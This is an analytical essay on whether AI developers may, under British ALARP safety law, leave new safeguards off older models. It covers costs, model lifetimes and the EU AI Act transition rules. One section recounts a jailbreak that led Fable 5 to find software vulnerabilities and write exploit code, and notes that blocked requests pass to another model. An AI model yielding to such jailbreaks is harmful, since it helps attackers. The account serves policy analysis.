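A hosted model is one part of the developer's service, which also includes filters that check requests and answers, monitors that look for misuse, and rules about who may have an account. If the installation is the model alone, it becomes existing plant when its training ends. If the installation is the whole service, the developer rebuilds it continually, and a new model is more like a replacement reactor on a working site.

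The second reading is better for safety law because section 3 concerns how an employer conducts its undertaking, which would include the whole service. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from researchers at the University of York, takes a similar whole-system approach. On this reading, a developer could claim the concession for a change that meant retraining the model, which is slow and expensive, but would struggle to claim it for a new filter. The clause for existing safety instrumented systems can similarly excuse an old trip's design but not the procedures around it.

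Instead of hosting a model, some developers release its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anybody can run a copy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that such models are difficult to control after release. The developer can't add a filter to a copy on somebody else's computer, just as a company that has sold thousands of storage tanks can't modify them if it has no right to enter the buyers' depots. Almost all the reasonably practicable precautions for open-weight models therefore come before release.

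### What to compare the risk with

HSE's baseline for a retrofit is the plant's current condition. AI developers often use a different comparison, called marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers choose inconsistent baselines, including human performance. A developer can make a model look safer by comparing it with a rival's model instead of a search engine.

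The natural baseline for a retrofit is the service as it runs today, including its safeguards and known faults. If users have found a way around a filter, the developer should treat the filter as partly broken, just as the owner of a corroded tank should account for the corrosion.

Rival models can reduce the benefit of a safeguard. If half the people a new safeguard would stop could get equally dangerous help elsewhere, it would prevent half as much harm, and its ratio of cost to benefit would double. This argument may be correct, but if every developer relied on it, none would fit the safeguard. The railways had a similar problem with automatic train protection (ATP), because the equipment on the track had no benefit until other companies fitted their trains.

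### What one change costs

The biggest difference from existing plant is that a developer that hosts its model can change it once and protect every user the same day, whereas the owner of 50 depots has to fit 50 valves. The developer also doesn't have to survey old pipework or send divers to the seabed. This removes much of the usual reason for the concession.

Retrofits to a model still cost money. Engineers must build and test the safeguard, and customers whose software depends on the model may have to check that the software still works. A safeguard that blocks dangerous requests will also block some harmless ones, which may drive users away. The developer could count the lost income, but not the users' inconvenience, under the rule that only the dutyholder's own sacrifice matters.

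Some safeguards cost more the more people use them. Suppose a service answers a billion requests a day and checking each one costs 0.005p. The check then costs £50,000 a day, or about £18 million a year. As with extra inspections at a plant, the model's remaining life hardly affects whether the check is worth it. A developer can use the short-life argument only for costs it pays at the start, such as retraining.

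### How long models serve

Chemical plants run for decades, but hosted models often last for less than two years. The retirement schedules and notices that OpenAI and Anthropic published for 2025 and 2026 include these:

| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, for software developers | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
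| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, in ChatGPT | May 2024 | February 2026 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |

Every model in the table would have met ONR's ten-year limit for short-life arguments on the day of its release. The limit therefore doesn't distinguish old models from new ones, and a developer could use it to refuse an expensive safeguard for a model released only a week earlier.

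ONR requires the dates to be irrevocably fixed, and the retirement dates of AI models are not. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying users within days, after complaints. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again the following February, but software developers could still use it. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so it could put a retired model back into service. The cracked graphite core of an old reactor limits its remaining life more firmly than any of these schedules limits a model's.

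A safeguard can also outlast the model it protects. A filter that works on one model can often be adapted for its successor, whereas a valve rarely moves to the next refinery. An owner who counts only the old model's last few months would therefore leave out most of the benefit. (Whether the developer may wait and fit the safeguard only to the successor is a separate question.)

### Whether AI has any good practice

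For frontier AI, Feakins and colleagues found no equivalent of the established standards from which engineers in other industries derive their safety requirements.

The nearest substitute is what developers have promised. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies share several elements, including capability thresholds that trigger new precautions, security for the model's weights, and safeguards on its use. These elements are broad, and their details vary widely between companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks at between 8% and 35%. One framework got 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because its developer promised to avoid "severe harm" without defining it.

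Feakins and colleagues compare the developers' safety levels with the SILs that grade automatic trips, but the resemblance is fairly loose. A SIL 2 trip fails at most 1 time in 100 when needed, whereas a developer's safety level usually specifies a set of precautions and gives no failure rate. An inspector could check that the precautions were in place without learning how much risk they removed.

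Until HSE recognises them, these policies would not count as good practice under the 1974 Act. The EU goes further than HSE would. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to a "state of the art" that "goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025), a more demanding standard than British owners of existing plant have ever faced. With no recognised practice to rely on, a British regulator would have to weigh costs against risks directly, even though the risk of an AI catastrophe is much harder to estimate than that of a tank fire.

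### A safeguard for a model with one year left

Suppose a safeguard costs £20 million, all of it at the start, and the model has one year left. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that during the year somebody will use the model to cause an event that kills 10,000 people, and the safeguard would halve that chance. It would prevent

10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 0.5 deaths,

which is worth £1 million at £2 million a life. The ratio of cost to benefit is 20, so the developer could refuse the safeguard even if gross disproportion began at a factor of 10. If the event would kill 100,000 people, the ratio is 2 and the developer would have to fit it. If the safeguard also protected later models for another three years, the original ratio would fall from 20 to about 5.

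The probability matters more than any of these choices:

| Chance of the event in the year | Ratio if it kills 10,000 | Ratio if it kills 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

The estimated cost of the safeguard is probably right to within a factor of two, but informed people could disagree about the probability of a catastrophe by a factor of a thousand. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), records continuing disagreement about both what the risks are and how likely they are. Analysts of chemical plants can at least count leaks and broken valves. If a thousand models each ran for a year without a catastrophe, that would show with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance per model was below about 1 in 300. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 model-years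 without a catastrophe. Both calculations assume that the models are alike, although in practice they differ.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. For the event that kills 10,000, the ratio reaches 10 when the chance is 1 in 5,000. If the 1974 Act applied and gross disproportion began at 10, a developer accused of leaving out the safeguard would have to prove that the chance was lower than that. Without the Act, critics have to prove that it was higher. Neither side has the evidence, so whoever bears the burden will probably lose.

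*Reducing risks, protecting people* explains that when the likelihood of harm is very uncertain, HSE gives more weight to the consequences and does not accept a lack of scientific certainty as a reason to do nothing about a serious hazard. It considers credible scenarios instead of relying on a single estimate of probability. AI developers do something similar when they set thresholds by what a model can do. Testing can provide evidence of those capabilities. Constantin reports, for example, that two OpenAI tools broke AISI's hardest hacking test within five hours. This is good evidence of what an attacker could attempt, but very little evidence of how often attackers will try.

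Under this approach, the argument about the £20 million safeguard is over whether an event that kills 100,000 people is credible. If it is, a regulator would probably require the safeguard. Regulators also have to exclude speculative events, because otherwise anybody could justify any precaution by imagining a bad enough disaster. HSE can use evidence from decades of accidents to judge what is credible at a refinery, but for AI the judgement would depend mostly on tests and expert opinion.

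The calculation also assumes that the model should be running at all. ONR regards it as unacceptable for the chance of a nuclear accident that eventually kills 100 or more people to exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. The model in the example has ten times that chance of killing 10,000 people, or five times with the safeguard fitted. But the risk to an individual in Britain would be well inside HSE's broadly acceptable band. Nobody with the power to enforce a limit has set one for AI models, either on large accidents or on individual risk.

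## Whether a developer may leave a new safeguard to its next model

In the last example, a developer could refuse a £20 million safeguard because its model had one year left. That developer probably has another model in training, and building the safeguard into that one would cost less. HSE once accepted a similar delay on chemical sites, where it left the larger reductions in societal risk until owners replaced their plant. A developer could add that it replaces its models every year or two, so the delay would be short.

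### The argument for waiting

The argument at its strongest is:

1. Adding the safeguard to the present model would be very expensive, or would make the model worse for the people who use it.
2. The developer will soon retire the present model, so the safeguard would have little time to do any good.
3. Until then, cheaper interim measures will remove much of the risk.
4. The risk that remains in the meantime is tolerable.
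5. So the cost of adding the safeguard now is grossly disproportionate, and the developer may leave it to the next model.

British regulators have accepted reasons like these for old plant. Whether they work for an AI model depends largely on the kind of safeguard. Suppose one safeguard requires retraining the model, which costs £6 million and prevents harm worth £100,000 a month (one death every 20 months). Another, a filter on requests and answers, costs £200,000 to build and £50,000 a month to run, and prevents 60% as much harm.

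| Months the model has left | Retraining: cost ÷ benefit | Filter: cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 30 | 2.5 |

If gross disproportion begins at a factor of 10, the developer may refuse to retrain a model with less than six months left. It has to build the filter even if only two months remain, whether the factor is 10 or 3.

### Whether the retirement date is fixed

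ONR accepts a short remaining life only if the end date is irrevocably fixed. *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's schedule for retiring its Claude models, calls the retirement dates "tentative" and gives only the earliest possible date for models in full use. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, will retire "not sooner than" 9 November 2027.

A promise that a model will last at least a year is useful to customers, but the argument for waiting depends on a promise that it will last no longer than a year. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest retirement date on 15 October 2026 and was still in full use in late November.

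A retirement date becomes firmer when Anthropic gives notice, at least 60 days ahead. On 23 November it told customers that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027, so it could now credibly say that the model had two months left. But notice doesn't always come with a date. Anthropic stopped recommending Claude Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026 and more than five months later had not announced when it would retire. Amazon and Google also set their own dates for the copies of Claude they run, so a model can stay in use after Anthropic retires it.

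The most obvious objection to letting the developer wait is that it controls the timing. It can refuse a safeguard because retirement is near and then keep the model, as the owner of the reactor plant did when it extended the plant's life five years at a time. The remedy is to accept the refusal only on the condition that, if the developer postpones retirement, it adds the safeguard or withdraws the model.

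### What it costs to change a model in service

In June 2026 the US government in effect forced Anthropic to do a hurried retrofit. On 9 June Anthropic had released two models built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

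Anthropic's repair, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and the commerce secretary wrote in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

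The episode lasted 19 days. Owners of fuel depots had two to five years to fit automatic shutdown, and some had 20 years to improve their bunds. So a developer would struggle to show that a new filter is too slow or too difficult to add to a model in service. Retraining the model might take much longer, and this case doesn't show how long.

Most of the cost came from the suspension order, since the two models earned little or nothing while suspended. A developer that built the same classifier voluntarily could keep its model running during the work, so under HSE's rules it couldn't count income lost to a suspension. It could count the engineers' time and any customers it lost through false alarms. Anthropic admits that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

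Fable 5's biology safeguards also support the reply that hurried changes can introduce faults, because they were too broad at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a revision on 7 August that cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Users had put up with those interruptions for several weeks. But Anthropic corrected the fault while the model was in service, which is rarely possible with a badly placed valve. The risk of a clumsy first version is a reason to test a safeguard for a few weeks before adding it, but a weak reason to wait a year.

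It is less clear how much risk the new classifier removed. Anthropic tested its older models and some rivals' models, and all of them could write the same demonstration code, including the small Haiku 4.5. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models tested. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards refuse the request, the user may still get the help. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding the jailbreak harmless, but if the finding is right, a developer in the same position could fairly argue that the classifier's benefit was small.

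### Misusers can choose the older model

In late November 2026 Anthropic's schedule listed 16 Claude models in full use and two more that it no longer recommended but hadn't yet switched off. If a new safeguard protects only the newest model, someone it blocks can try the other 17, except those open only to trusted partners. Old industrial plant doesn't have this problem, because a good shutdown system on one petrol tank doesn't make an overflow more likely at a nearby depot.

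The calculation for the retraining safeguard therefore omits the harm done by people who go back to the old model. Suppose the next model has the safeguard, and half the people it stops go back to the old model and succeed there. The safeguard on the next model then prevents £50,000 of harm a month instead of £100,000. Retraining the old model would prevent the other £50,000, as well as the £100,000 of harm a month by people who were already using it. With six months left, the ratio of cost to benefit falls from 10 to 6.7, and at a threshold of 10 the developer can no longer claim that the cost of retraining is close to grossly disproportionate.

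The usual reason for leaving a new safeguard off older models is that they are less capable, so misusers gain less from them. That is often true, and it justifies giving a weaker model weaker protection permanently. Anthropic roughly followed this reasoning with Fable 5, setting the classifiers to block far more borderline requests than in any earlier launch because the underlying model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. But a developer who relies on this reasoning has to test the old model on the harm in question. In the Amazon case, the older models turned out to be capable enough to help misusers.

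A developer can cheaply make an old model less attractive to misusers. It can close the model to new customers, so that someone the new model has refused can't open an account to use the old one. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's retirement policy, *Model Deprecations*, a model due for retirement was "no longer available for new customers", but the current version doesn't include that restriction. A developer can also send risky requests to a better-protected model. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would do this with sensitive ChatGPT conversations, whichever model the user had chosen.

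Interim measures like these make waiting defensible, but they can also become an excuse not to retrain. With the filter running, retraining a model with a year left would prevent only another £40,000 of harm a month, and its ratio of cost to benefit would rise from 5 to 12.5. Under HSE's old rule of judging every option against the same baseline, a developer who could have chosen both measures at once can't use the filter to avoid retraining.

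### Withdrawing the model instead

ONR expects an operator whose risk is above the upper limit to stop unless there is no safer alternative. The operator of a waste store may well have no alternative, but a developer usually does. Anthropic recommends a replacement for every model it retires, and customers who move to it keep paying. Withdrawing a model therefore costs the developer much less than closing a plant costs its owner.

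The June order shows that a developer can switch off a globally used model within hours. It does not show when a developer should, because nobody weighed the cost against the risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the decision as arbitrary, made without formal testing or agreed thresholds, and disruptive for customers everywhere. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Anthropic's objection that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

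Others were more worried about what the order meant for regulation. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes American policy as volatile, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the order in effect turned a voluntary framework into a licensing system. A British prohibition under section 22 of the 1974 Act would at least depend on the risk of injury. The American order used export law, which, as Transformer notes, is not designed for judging whether a model is safe.

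Businesses that build software around an older model need time to test a replacement. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges that retiring a model also has drawbacks for researchers and for users who value it, and may pose risks to AI safety and to the welfare of the models themselves. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users objected to its removal.

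Most of this would not count under the ALARP test, but new dangers would. According to Just Security, allied governments were already relying on Mythos for cybersecurity work, and withdrawing it may leave their systems easier to attack. A regulator could also consider customers' needs when setting the timing, as regulators did when they spread the work at fuel depots over several years to protect supplies. That would support a few weeks' notice, but not leaving the old model unprotected in the meantime if a filter would help.

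### A watermark for older models

Anthropic has extended at least one new measure, a watermark, to most of its older models. The EU AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. A watermark prevents fraud and confusion more than injury, so the ALARP duty wouldn't cover most of its benefits, but it is a fair test of whether developers can upgrade models already in service.

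Anthropic first added marks identifying AI-generated content to the output of its new models. Models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 had to have these marks from the first day, and the United Nations University noted at the time that older models were not yet covered. By November, Anthropic had extended marking to older models. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists three forms: watermarks in text from Anthropic's own products, watermarks in text from its cloud partners, and signed labels in files. Of the 11 older models listed, seven had all three forms and four had only one.

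One of the four was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic retired on 30 November. The company had added a mark to a model it was about to retire. Under the argument for waiting, it could have skipped this work. However, the text watermark on Sonnet 4.6 may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how random the model's answers are.

Why did the older models get watermarks at all? The likely reason is that the law set a date for them.

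### How the law treats models already released

The EU AI Act has no single rule for older AI. Article 111 sets different terms for different duties, and the EU amended it in July 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the current text, which comes to this:

| What the rules cover | What counts as older | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
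| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | On the EU market before 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | On the market before 2 August 2026 | Comply by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | On the market before the rules apply, in December 2027 or August 2028 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly (systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030) |
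| Banned uses, such as making sexual images of people without their consent | No exemption for age | Stop when the ban applies |

A model's age is counted from the day it first became available in the EU, because the Act defines "placing on the market" as the first making available (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the definitions). A customer who signs up in 2027 to a model from early 2025 is therefore still legally using an older model.

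The two-year allowance for general-purpose models outlasted the models. By 15 June 2026, more than a year before the deadline, Anthropic's schedule showed every Claude model from before August 2025 as retired, so the allowance was in effect a complete exemption on Anthropic's own platforms. It gave the owners of a short-lived product about as much time as Britain gave the owners of slam-door carriages that had been running for decades.

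The marking deadline was much tighter. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, gave providers four months to adapt without disrupting the market. That is shorter than the remaining life of most models, so developers had to do the work or retire the model early. The two deadlines suggest that a transition period makes developers improve their old models only if it ends well before they would have retired those models anyway.

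The European Commission's guidelines for older general-purpose models are not legally binding but will guide its enforcement. According to Orrick's law firm summary, *EU Commission* (2025), developers needn't retrain an older model, or make it unlearn material, where that is not feasible. They must disclose and justify any missing information about the model. This is the closest thing in the EU rules to the British concession. It is less strict about explanation than about work, though, because a developer that finds retraining feasible but very expensive cannot rely on a gross disproportion test.

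The EU rule for high-risk systems is a grandfather clause. Once a provider has lawfully put one unit on the market, it can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This is like letting a company build new fuel depots to the old drawings. The clause for old safety trips in IEC 61511 requires the owner to determine that the equipment is operating safely, but the EU clause has no such condition. A provider considering a major safety improvement may therefore keep the old design to avoid losing the exemption.

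The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires more of the developers that sign it. For the most capable models, they commit to appropriate safety measures throughout a model's life, which is hard to reconcile with leaving a known gap until the next model.

American state law mostly relies on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks. Neither sets a date by which models already released must match newer ones. A Californian developer that promises in its framework to protect every model it offers would have to keep that promise, but it need not make one. Companies that set their own targets for old safety trips have the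 same freedom.

### When waiting would pass the ALARP test

If a British court or regulator judged a developer as it would judge the owner of an old plant, I think the developer could leave a safeguard to its next model only where all of the following were true:

- The safeguard means changing the model itself, and the cost is grossly disproportionate even after counting every month the model may run and everybody who may switch to it from a better-protected one.
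- The developer has announced a retirement date that applies on every platform, and will add the safeguard or withdraw the model if the date moves.
- Filters, monitoring and limits on new accounts are already working.
- The safeguard is not yet recognised good practice for models in service. If it were, a cost calculation alone wouldn't excuse the gap.
- The risk in the meantime is below a limit that somebody other than the developer has set.

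No developer can yet meet the last condition, because nobody has set such a limit for AI models. A developer would have to argue for a figure of its own. A court might accept one for a safeguard against ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, but would find it much harder to do so for a safeguard against a credible risk of catastrophe.

For a harm of the ordinary kind, the £6 million retraining has a ratio of about 30, before allowing for people who switch models, if the developer has given two months' notice, closed the model to new customers and switched on the filter. That developer has a good case for waiting. For another developer with the same model but an earliest retirement date ten months away, the ratio is 6, so it has to retrain at a threshold of 10 but could refuse at a threshold of 3. If it refused and then kept the model for 20 months, the ratio would turn out to be 3, and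 the refusal would have depended on a date that the developer was free to move.
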